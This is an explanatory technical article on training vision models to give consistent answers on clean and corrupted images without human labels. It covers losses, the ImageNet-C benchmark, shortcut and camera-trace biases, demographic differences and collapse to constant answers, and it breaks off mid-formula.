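# Training vision models to resist image corruption without human labels: how consistency between clean and corrupted views works and where it fails

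## What corruption-consistency training does and the terms it uses

Corruption-consistency training teaches a computer-vision model to give the same answer on a corrupted image as on the clean original. A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that is meant to leave the content recognisable. The training program corrupts the clean image itself, so it has both versions. It uses a model's answer on the clean version as the target for the corrupted one, so this step needs no human labels.

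The weakness it addresses has been known for a decade. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, showed two neighbouring video frames that a person cannot tell apart. A leading classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. Visible damage does more harm. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) reported that the error of then-modern classifiers rose from 22% on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to 64% on corrupted copies.

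### One training step

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier with three classes is given a photograph of a fox. It computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. On the clean view, the original photograph, the probabilities are fox 0.90, dog 0.08, cat 0.02. On the corrupted view, a copy with added noise, they are fox 0.30, dog 0.60, cat 0.10, so the classifier answers "dog". A gap like this is called a corruption bias if it recurs systematically across images.

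A training step works on the gap directly:

1. The program copies the photograph and corrupts the copy, usually picking the type of corruption or its severity (its strength) at random.
2. A teacher model processes the clean view, and its output becomes the target. A student model processes the corrupted view. Teacher and student can be two networks, or one network run twice.
3. The program computes a consistency loss, a number that grows with the difference between the two outputs.
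4. It works out how each of the student's weights affects that number and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

With the most common loss for probabilities (forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, explained below), the push on each raw score is the target probability minus the student's probability. Here the push is +0.60 for fox, −0.52 for dog and −0.08 for cat. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the teacher had mistaken the clean fox for a dog, the same step would have trained the student to repeat the mistake on the noisy copy.

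Data augmentation, the older practice, adds corrupted copies to the training set and trains the model to predict the human label for them. Zheng and colleagues tried it with random pixel noise on an image-ranking task, and the ranking score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at noise strength 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2. The network was underfitting, meaning it no longer learned the original task well. They therefore computed the task loss only on clean images and used the noisy copies only for the consistency loss, a method they named stability training. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff later compared the two approaches on ImageNet in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019). Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific transformations, helped more consistently against distortions absent from training, and depended less on its settings.

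### The general objective

Written for a whole training set, the step above becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\Big[\,D\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\ \mathrm{sg}[\,g(x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a clean image, $T$ is a corruption of some type and severity, and $T(x)$ is the corrupted view.
- $f_\theta$ is the student, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, which training adjusts.
- $g$ is the teacher, and $g(x)$ its output on the clean view.
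- $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. It tells the program to treat the target as a fixed number when it computes the update.
- $D$ is the consistency loss.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,T}$ is the average over images and corruptions, which the program estimates from a small batch at a time.

Methods differ mainly in their choice of $g$, $D$ and $T$. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts the teacher and student from the same pretrained network, then permanently freezes the teacher. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes NOPD, a method for models that answer questions about pictures. NOPD uses a single network as both teacher and student, so the teacher improves or degrades along with the student.

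The stop-gradient matters most in that second arrangement. Without it, training can reduce the loss in our example either by raising the fox probability on the noisy view or by lowering it on the clean view, where it was right. If training keeps doing the latter, the model collapses, meaning it gives nearly the same output for every input. The formula of Zheng and colleagues has no stop-gradient, but it includes a labelled task loss, which penalizes constant outputs.

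Some variants don't use a clean target. *ByteAction* (2026), which uses the name "Corruption Consistency Training", makes a mildly and a heavily corrupted copy of each image's byte stream and trains the model to give matching predictions on the two. *ByteAction* argues that the gap between a badly corrupted view and an intact one becomes too wide to close. The drawback is that neither prediction is then the best the model can give.

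### Measuring the difference between two outputs

For probabilities the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $q_i$ for the teacher's probability of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the student's. The forward and reverse versions are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Both divergences are zero only when the two outputs are identical, but they weight errors differently. In the fox example, the forward divergence is about 0.80, and nearly all of it comes from the fox term, because the teacher gave fox a very high probability and the student did not. The reverse divergence is about 1.04, and the dog term is the largest, because the student gave dog a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.08. Forward KL therefore mainly penalizes low student probability on classes the teacher rates as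 likely, while reverse KL mainly penalizes high student probability on classes the teacher rates as unlikely. NOPD uses reverse KL.

Zheng and colleagues name KL divergence as their loss for classifiers, but the formula they print is a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i$. The two differ only by a term that depends solely on the teacher's output, so they produce the same update if a stop-gradient keeps that output fixed, but not otherwise.

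Many vision models don't predict classes that could be compared. An image encoder, for example, turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. Other programs use the embedding to search, sort or classify pictures. Corruption can move an embedding a long way. Zheng and colleagues found a photograph whose embedding was about as far from that of its JPEG copy, at quality 50, as from that of a quite different picture, so a program that finds duplicates by distance can't tell the copy from the different picture.

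The standard loss for embeddings is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. As an example of the arithmetic, the fox probabilities give $(0.60^2+0.52^2+0.08^2)/3\approx 0.21$. Alexis and colleagues use squared error for their embeddings and add a KL term for attention maps, which record how much weight the network gives each patch of the image.

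### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The common benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
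| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

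$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f.$$

The second quantity is the mean corruption error, or mCE, normally given as a percentage. AlexNet's score is defined as 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, scored 76.7, meaning it made on average about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it was wrong 76.7% of the time. Its scores varied widely between corruptions, with 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

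A model can also have a low mCE because it is more accurate on all images, clean or corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore give a relative version, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to the clean error rate. On that measure, they found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNets.

They also distinguish two easily confused properties. They define corruption robustness as the probability that a model labels a corrupted image correctly, and perturbation robustness as the probability that its answer on a slightly altered image matches its own answer on the original. A consistency loss trains something close to perturbation robustness, which needs no labels, in the hope of improving corruption robustness, which can only be measured with labels. The model's accuracy on clean images limits how much this can help. ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.9% of clean images, so a version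 that gave every corrupted image the same answer as its clean original would still be wrong on 23.9% of them.

Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports an mCE over 49 corruptions with a different reference model, so its numbers cannot be compared directly with those above. *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. Scores may also depend on what a model saw in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked that networks not train on the 15 test corruptions, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, and that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off. Among large encoders, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C for its encoder, compared with 22.7 for PEcore and 24.1 for its predecessor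 DINOv2 (lower is better). It is hard to know how much of such a score reflects resistance to new corruptions and how much reflects familiarity with corruptions seen in training.

The corruptions are synthetic, which raised early doubts about whether results on them predict performance outside the benchmark. They seem to for blur, at least. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on synthetic blur tracked results on these photographs.

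### What "without human annotation" covers

"Without human labels" describes only the consistency step, in which a model rather than a person provides the target for a given clean image and corruption. The finished system may still depend on labels. The answers to four questions show whether a particular method does.

1. Did labels help to train the teacher? Zheng and colleagues first trained their network on its original task, with labels for classification, and began stability training only in the fine-tuning phase. Alexis and colleagues start from DINO, an encoder that learned from images alone. NOPD starts from general-purpose vision-language models, a kind of system whose later training, as its own paper notes, usually relies on human-annotated data.
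2. Does a supervised loss run beside the consistency loss? In stability training the full objective is $L_0+\alpha L_{\text{stability}}$, where $L_0$ is the original task loss, $L_{\text{stability}}$ the consistency loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For a classifier, $L_0$ compares predictions with human labels. AugMix, the recipe of Hendrycks and colleagues, also has a labelled term.
3. Does labelled fine-tuning come afterwards? Alexis and colleagues use no class labels while the student learns from the teacher, but they then fine-tune the student on labelled, corrupted images, and their accuracy figures come from after that stage. The ImageNet-C score of DINOv3 likewise comes from a small classifier that its developers trained on ImageNet labels on top of the frozen encoder.
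4. Did labelled validation data guide the choice of settings? This is the easiest one to miss. NOPD trains without answers, yet its paper compares loss functions by accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark with known answers. Reverse KL scored 80.4 and forward KL 78.1, and reverse KL is the default. MathVista is also one of the benchmarks on which the paper reports its gains.

A "yes" to any of these questions changes what someone without labels can expect from the method, though it is not a defect in itself. For example, a hospital with ten thousand unlabelled scans can run the consistency step, but it cannot reproduce an accuracy figure that depended on labelled fine-tuning.

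Lao (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that even a pipeline with no labels contains human supervision, because people chose the images and decided which changes a model should ignore. Flipping a picture left to right is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Similarly, whoever includes blur in $T$ in the objective above has judged that blur does not alter the right answer. Lao considers the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction is only verbal. He answers that this is a reason to state the choices, and he proposes a short checklist of disclosures, including the pretraining data and the changes the model is trained to ignore. Lao's argument seems right, and it is why "without human annotation" is a safer description than "unsupervised".

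### Robustness and debiasing

Researchers present most of this work as research on robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for instance, uses the term "corruption robustness", and searching for that phrase will find far more of the literature than searching for "bias". Here, "debiasing" means removing corruption bias, the systematic shift between a model's outputs on clean and corrupted views.

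Elsewhere in machine learning, "bias" usually refers to shortcut bias, a model's reliance on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives a typical example, a bird classifier that looks at the background instead of the bird. The classifier can make this mistake even on a clean photograph, in which case its prediction for that photograph is no use as a training target. In *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), "unsupervised debiasing" means that the method starts without information about what the bias is, though all the class labels may be available.

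## Checking whether the bias is one this training can remove

Consistency training corrects one part of a model's error and passes the rest on to the student. The size of the part it can correct limits what a training run can achieve, so it is worth estimating beforehand. A few hundred labelled images are enough for a rough estimate of both parts.

### Two parts of one error

Write $y$ for the correct answer, with 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The error on a corrupted view is then

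$$f(T(x))-y=\big[f(T(x))-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-y\big].$$

The first bracket is the shift the corruption causes, and the second is the error the model already makes on the clean view. For the earlier fox photograph, the error on the noisy view is −0.70 for fox, +0.60 for dog and +0.10 for cat. The noise causes −0.60, +0.52 and +0.08 of this, and the remaining −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02 are the error on the clean view.

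Because the consistency loss doesn't use the correct answer, it can reduce only the first bracket. Once the student matches a frozen teacher, that bracket is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's error on the clean image.

The following counts are invented. They describe a model that is right on 90% of clean images and on 60% of corrupted ones.

| | Right on corrupted view | Wrong on corrupted view | Total |
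|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean view | 590 | 310 | 900 |
| Wrong on clean view | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Training can correct the model's errors on the 310 images that it classifies correctly when clean but not when corrupted. A student that always agrees with the frozen teacher gets the 900 images that the teacher classifies correctly when clean right and the other 100 wrong, so its accuracy on corrupted images rises from 60% to 90%. Those 100 include 10 images that the model had got right only on the corrupted view. If 40 of the 100 clean errors are birds that the classifier judged by their background, the student repeats all 40 errors on the corrupted views.

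The 90% limit applies when the student agrees perfectly with a frozen teacher. A student that disagrees with its teacher on some images can end up slightly above or below it. Training with a labelled loss as well as the consistency loss can change the second bracket too, in which case the limit no longer applies. This matters for the study of faces at the end of this section.

The model's answers on the clean and corrupted views can be compared without labels, and in the example they differ on at least 320 images. Checking whether the clean answers are accurate enough to copy requires labelled images. With 300 of them, an estimated clean accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

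### Four assumptions and a check for each

Training towards the clean answer makes sense if four things are true.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The clean output is a good reference | The student learns the teacher's mistakes | Score the teacher on labelled clean images, separately for each group that matters |
| The content survives the corruption | The student learns to guess | Show people only the corrupted views and count how often they can name the content |
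| The corruption does not signal the class | The model reads the damage instead of the object | Tabulate corruption against class, then test with the pairing changed |
| The training corruptions resemble those met in use | The gain stays confined to the training corruptions | Leave some types out of training and test on them |

Whether an image's content survives depends mainly on how severe the corruption is, and resemblance depends on which corruptions the program draws from. The other two assumptions can be false for a data set before the program corrupts any images.

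A teacher with high average accuracy can still be a bad reference for some groups of images. Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcut bias, contains landbirds and waterbirds, usually on backgrounds that match the bird. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained classifier scored 97.3% on it on average, but 72.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If that classifier were the frozen teacher, a student whose answers on blurred pictures always matched the teacher's answers on the clean versions would also score 72.6% on that group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a hair-colour classifier scored 95.6% on average and 47.2% on its worst group. A vision-language model can also get a clean image wrong by answering from language patterns without using the picture.

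### When the corruption gives the class away

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) describes a modified version, Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images. Most images in each class have that class's usual corruption, such as motion blur for cars, and a small minority have a different one.

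A classifier can do well on such data by recognising the blur, and it learns to do this early in training. Morerio and colleagues tracked which training images a classifier got right as it learned. When it was right on 75% of them, the correlation between an image being classified correctly and having the usual corruption for its class was about 0.6, which means the classifier tended to learn images with the usual corruption before the others.

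Whether consistency training can undo this depends on which images the program has. If it has only the corrupted files, its "clean view" of a car is already blurred. The program adds noise to make the corrupted view, so both views are blurred. A model that recognises cars by their blur can give the same answer on both, so the loss is close to zero and training doesn't push the model to use features of the car itself. If the noise makes the blur harder to detect, the loss may even train the model to detect blur through noise.

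The outcome is different if undamaged originals exist and the program applies motion blur to all ten classes. The teacher classifies a sharp image of a frog as "frog", and the student is trained to match that prediction on the blurred version. A student that treats blur as a sign of a car is then penalized on the other nine classes. Both conditions are necessary. If the program blurred only cars, blur would still identify them, and without sharp originals, the teacher's predictions would also come from blurred images.

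The teacher can still undermine this training if it has learned the bias too. A teacher trained on the biased files may have learned that blur means "car" and no blur means something else, so it may label a sharp car "frog". The consistency step then trains the student to label the blurred car "frog", although the student previously got it right by relying on blur. The student stops depending on blur but becomes less accurate on cars. Scoring the teacher on uncorrupted images of every class is therefore worthwhile, and a lack of such images for any class is itself a warning sign.

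In an intermediate case, no clean originals exist, but the program's own corruption removes the tell-tale mark, as heavy blur removes fine noise. The student then has to rely on the rest of the picture, although its target may still come from a teacher that used the mark. How well this works has to be tested, and the best evidence comes from work on much fainter marks.

### Camera and compression traces

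Ordinary photographs have a weak version of the problem in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Cameras, resizing and JPEG compression leave traces in the pixels that people can't see but image encoders can detect.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 frozen encoders. They recompressed each ImageNet training picture with one of six mild JPEG settings, chosen at random, with a quality of 75, 85 or 95. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding alone. With the best contrastive vision-language encoders, which learn by matching pictures to captions as CLIP does, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Accuracy also passed 80% for the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing, where guessing gives 33%.

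To test for traces of the camera itself, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr. They kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate and blanked out the central 95% of each picture, so that its subject would provide little information. A classifier then had to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera, a task where guessing gives 11% accuracy. The classifier exceeded 20% with every contrastive vision-language encoder and 30% with some.

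An encoder might register a trace without the trace affecting how it represents the content, so Ramos and colleagues also ran a test in which the trace could help or mislead. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images. In one arrangement, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting. In the other, only images of the wrong classes shared it. The two accuracies would be equal if compression had no effect, but they differed widely for many of the encoders that learn from captions. They differed least for encoders that learn from images alone, such as the DINO family.

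The same experiment shows that an ordinary robustness test can miss the problem. When Ramos and colleagues gave all the training images one setting and the test image another, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. ImageNet-C is similar because it corrupts every class in the same way, so a good score on it is not evidence that the model ignores traces associated with particular classes.

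The effect also occurs with real cameras. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each encoder could use one photograph of a pair to find the other in a collection. An encoder's accuracy could be nearly perfect when the incorrect options came from a different type of camera than the query, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

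In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, randomly assigned one setting to each class, and varied how likely an image was to get its class's setting instead of a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As that likelihood rose, the network's features carried more information about the JPEG setting, and its answers depended more on that setting. The features also carried more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

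Strong links between class and compression setting lowered the network's accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images recompressed with the same pairing. A team that takes its test and training images from the same source could therefore mistake the network's use of such a link for better image recognition.

To measure how strongly a trace goes with the class in an existing collection, Stojnić and colleagues use Cramér's V,

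$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}},$$

- $\chi^2$ is the usual chi-squared statistic for a table of classes against settings.
- $n$ is the number of images.
- $k$ is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller.

A V of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. For JPEG settings, the reported values were 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, and encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces. Values this small are hard to interpret because, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, the formula above would give roughly 0.03 by chance alone. It helps to shuffle the class labels, compute V again and compare the two results. The experiment with assigned settings is much stronger evidence than the comparison of the two datasets.

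Camera settings had a similar effect in a test with captions. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which V between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera type and the worst at recognising content. Such associations arise unintentionally. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

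The researchers then tried two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training images. The second put an extra linear layer on top of the finished network and trained it against an opponent that learned to predict the JPEG setting. Training the opponent requires the true settings, but the program chose these when it recompressed the images, so no person had to supply them. In the table, a "gap" is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the arrangement in which the trace helps and the one in which it misleads.

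| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted (%) | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap | Accuracy on content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Extra layer | 31.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Each remedy reduced the gaps considerably but lowered accuracy by about one point. Using both lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and the JPEG setting could still be predicted better than chance. Altering the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 44.2% to 45.0%, which is further evidence that the benchmark hardly measures this kind of reliance.

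The result is a reason to include blur, colour changes and greyscale among the corruptions $T$. But these networks learned from human labels, without a consistency loss, so the result doesn't prove that a consistency loss would use those corruptions equally well. The DINO encoders are indirect evidence that it would, since they learn by matching altered views of an image and are among the least sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues note that even these encoders are not fully insensitive, and suggest this is because two views of one image come from the same file, so the trace helps to match them. Saving the two views with independently chosen JPEG settings is one precaution, but it varies only the last layer of compression and leaves older traces in place.

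Generated pictures don't provide a trace-free clean view either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way. The network still encoded and relied on traces about as much as one trained on photographs. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training data.

This work suggests checking a new data set's file properties first, such as format, compression and resolution, because they are available without labels. Tabulating them against the class, or against the teacher's answers if there are no labels, will reveal the most obvious links. If a link appears, testing the model with helpful and misleading traces shows whether it uses that link. However, Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to traces were better at telling generated images from real ones, so a team building such a detector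 may want to keep the traces.

### Methods that go after the shortcut itself

If the model's answers on clean images depend on a shortcut, a remedy has to change some of those answers. Two methods that sound similar to consistency training try to do this, and they work quite differently.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, begin by making an encoder more biased. They noticed that an encoder trained on data with a strong shortcut produces embeddings with less variety in them. They measure the variety by the effective rank,

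$$\rho=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i,$$

where the $\bar\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a table of embeddings, scaled to add up to 1. Each singular value reflects how much the embeddings vary along one independent direction. With two directions of equal size, $\rho$ is 0.69. If one direction accounts for 99% of the total, $\rho$ drops to 0.06.

To push an encoder that way on purpose, they add the rank loss

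$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2,$$

in which $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entries $i$ and $j$ of the embedding over a batch of images. Because of the minus sign, training lowers this loss by making the entries duplicate one another. The encoder can then represent only a few things, and in their experiments it kept the shortcut and lost the finer detail. No labels enter at this stage.

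The next step uses labels. Park and colleagues train a linear classifier on the biased encoder, treat the training images it gets wrong as probable exceptions to the shortcut, and give those images extra weight when they train the main classifier. On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the images followed the pattern, an ordinary classifier had memorised almost all of the exceptions, so its errors included only 0.06% of them. With the rank loss, the errors included 51.43% of the exceptions, and 71% of the misclassified images were exceptions.

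Finding half of the exceptions is useful, but the method works less well when several shortcuts overlap. In one test, handwritten digits appeared on two-colour backgrounds, and each colour usually went with a particular digit. The method's accuracy averaged 73.6% over the four combinations of helpful and misleading colours. When both colours were misleading, its accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 7.6% for ordinary training.

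The other method is CHORD, from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. The paper's subtitle refers to "cross-view consensus", which invites confusion, because a "view" there is the feature space of a different encoder. All the encoders see the same unaltered image, and no step involves a corrupted copy. CHORD starts from a trained classifier, freezes its encoder and proceeds as follows:

1. In each feature space, it computes the average embedding of every class and marks the images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land might be one of them.
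2. It returns to the features of the original classifier and learns to shrink the differences between marked and unmarked images of the same class.
3. It keeps the marked images that the shrinking brings back to their own class, on the reasoning that a shortcut had displaced them.
4. It retrains the classifier's last layer with these images making up half of every batch, drawing more often on those that several encoders support.

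CHORD needs class labels throughout, but the shortcut doesn't have to be identified in advance. It raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 72.6% to 93.1% and on the worst group of CelebA from 47.2% to 89.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.5% and from 95.6% to 90.8%, respectively. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4%, but average accuracy fell further, from 89.8% to 81.6%. The other six encoders contribute useful information, since worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 75.3% when Li and colleagues replaced all their proposed divisions with random ones. The main limitation is that CHORD never retrains the frozen encoder, which must therefore already contain the features that properly distinguish the classes.

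Both methods use class labels to identify the model's wrong answers, and a consistency loss lacks that information. With a moderately sized labelled set, a team could first reduce the classifier's errors on clean images with a method such as CHORD, then use the improved classifier as the teacher for a much larger unlabelled set. This order makes sense given how the error splits, because the student copies whatever errors the teacher still makes on clean images. However, this is an inference from the formula and would need its own test.

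### Differences between demographic groups

The claim that consistency training reduces demographic bias seems to contradict this. In *A Novel Approach for Bias Mitigation of Gender Classification Algorithms*, Krishnan and Rattani (2023) trained networks to classify faces as male or female and added a consistency loss between each face and an altered copy. The alterations included changing colour, brightness and contrast and erasing random patches. They report that accuracy differed less between groups after this training, and they say the method works without demographic labels.

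The work still relied on demographic labels. Krishnan and Rattani trained the classifier on gender labels, and gender is a demographic attribute. Ethnicity labels did not enter the loss, but the training images came from FairFace, a face dataset balanced across seven ethnic groups. They also chose their alterations partly because they had found that the photographs of Black women were darker than the others, and they needed ethnicity labels to measure the result. Their findings may not carry over to an unbalanced, unlabelled collection of faces.

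The next table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained with altered images and a consistency loss, both tested on FairFace test images. Each cell gives the ordinary classifier's figure first. "Spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

| Network | Overall accuracy (%) | Spread | Accuracy on Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 88.4 → 93.6 | 5.05 → 2.20 | 73.7 → 88.0 |
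| Vision Transformer | 92.8 → 94.5 | 2.85 → 1.91 | 84.9 → 90.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 93.7 → 93.9 | 2.32 → 1.93 | 90.2 → 89.7 |
| ResNet18 | 92.5 → 93.1 | 2.69 → 2.53 | 84.5 → 88.2 |

The spread fell for all four networks, and most for the one with the weakest starting point. But accuracy fell slightly for Black women with EfficientNet-V2, and from 89.6% to 87.9% for Black men with ResNet18. A variant that altered the features instead of the image increased the spread for ResNet18 from 2.69 to 2.82. On UTKFace, a second collection of faces, the ordinary EfficientNet-V2 had a spread of 1.81, and every version with a consistency loss had a larger one, up to 2.83.

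Krishnan and Rattani tested on unaltered faces, so their gains are in the second bracket, the clean error. A consistency loss with a frozen teacher can't reduce that error, but their networks had no frozen teacher and learned from gender labels at the same time, so their answers on clean images could improve. In the main comparison, the ordinary classifier trained with a standard set of random alterations, while the other versions used a different set and added the consistency loss, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

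The study is thus reasonable evidence that a consistency loss can help a classifier trained with labels treat groups more evenly, but it doesn't show that the label-free step does so alone. If the DenseNet121 from the "before" column were a frozen teacher, a student that perfectly matched its predictions on clean photographs would be right on 73.7% of corrupted photographs of Black women, the same as the teacher on clean ones.

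Some of the difference between groups may still come from image corruption, and this training can remove that part. If a model fails on certain faces because the photographs are dark, darkening well-lit photographs of the same people should cause similar errors, and brightening the dark photographs should remove some errors. A team can run that comparison for each group before training. Errors that stay the same at every level of brightness have another cause, and training for consistency between light and dark copies won't remove them.

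## Choosing a target that rules out constant answers

A consistency loss compares two outputs of a model without checking either against what is in the picture. A model can therefore minimize the loss by ignoring the picture and always giving the same output. Whether training produces such a model depends mainly on where the target comes from and whether it can change during training.

### Why agreement alone is not enough

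Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, prove this in a few lines for models that answer questions about pictures. A reward for agreement alone is

$$r(o,o')=\mathbb{1}\big[a(o)=a(o')\big],$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the model's responses to two views of an image, $a(\cdot)$ extracts the final answer from a response, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not.

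1. Pick any fixed answer $a_0$, and take a model that gives $a_0$ to every image and every question.
2. Both responses in each pair then contain $a_0$, so the reward is always 1, the maximum.
3. On every question whose correct answer isn't $a_0$, the model's accuracy is zero.

The consistency loss has the same flaw when the same network produces both outputs. If $f_\theta$ gives the same probabilities $c$ for every input, the loss is $D(c,c)=0$ for every image and corruption, so adding images or using harsher corruptions doesn't rule out constant answers.

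The proof shows that a constant answer is one of the best solutions. It doesn't show that training will reach that solution, but this sometimes happens. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a language model trained on mathematics problems and rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. The model learned to give "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning steps were correct, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

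The next table shows how such a collapse would affect a hypothetical classifier. The test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the classifier starts with the accuracies used in the previous section.

| Stage | Agreement between views (%) | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Clean images labelled "frog" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Early | 85 | 62 | 58 | 42 |
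| Late | 97 | 24 | 23 | 85 |
| End | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement rises at every stage. By the end, the classifier labels every image "frog", which is correct for the 100 frogs and wrong for the other 900. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy also falls from 30 points to zero, so a team that tracked only that gap would think the training had worked.

### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | Loss for a constant output | Labels needed in this step |
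|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient in a single network | Zero | No |
| Frozen teacher | Above zero | No |
| Slowly averaged teacher | Zero once the teacher is constant too | No |
| Term that keeps clean outputs near the original model's | Above zero | No |
| Supervised term or correctness check | Above zero | Yes |

A stop-gradient keeps training from lowering the loss by moving the target directly. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) measured its effect on an encoder trained from scratch to give similar embeddings for two altered views of an image. A linear classifier on top of the encoder reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

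However, a constant output still has zero loss, and in a single network every update to the student also changes the teacher. Chen and He's design had a second component, a small "predictor" network that transforms one embedding before the comparison. When they removed it, accuracy was again 0.1%, despite the stop-gradient. Their loss ran in both directions, and in that case the algebra explains the failure. For a symmetric measure such as squared error, the gradient of

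$$\tfrac12 D(z_1,\mathrm{sg}[z_2])+\tfrac12 D(z_2,\mathrm{sg}[z_1])$$

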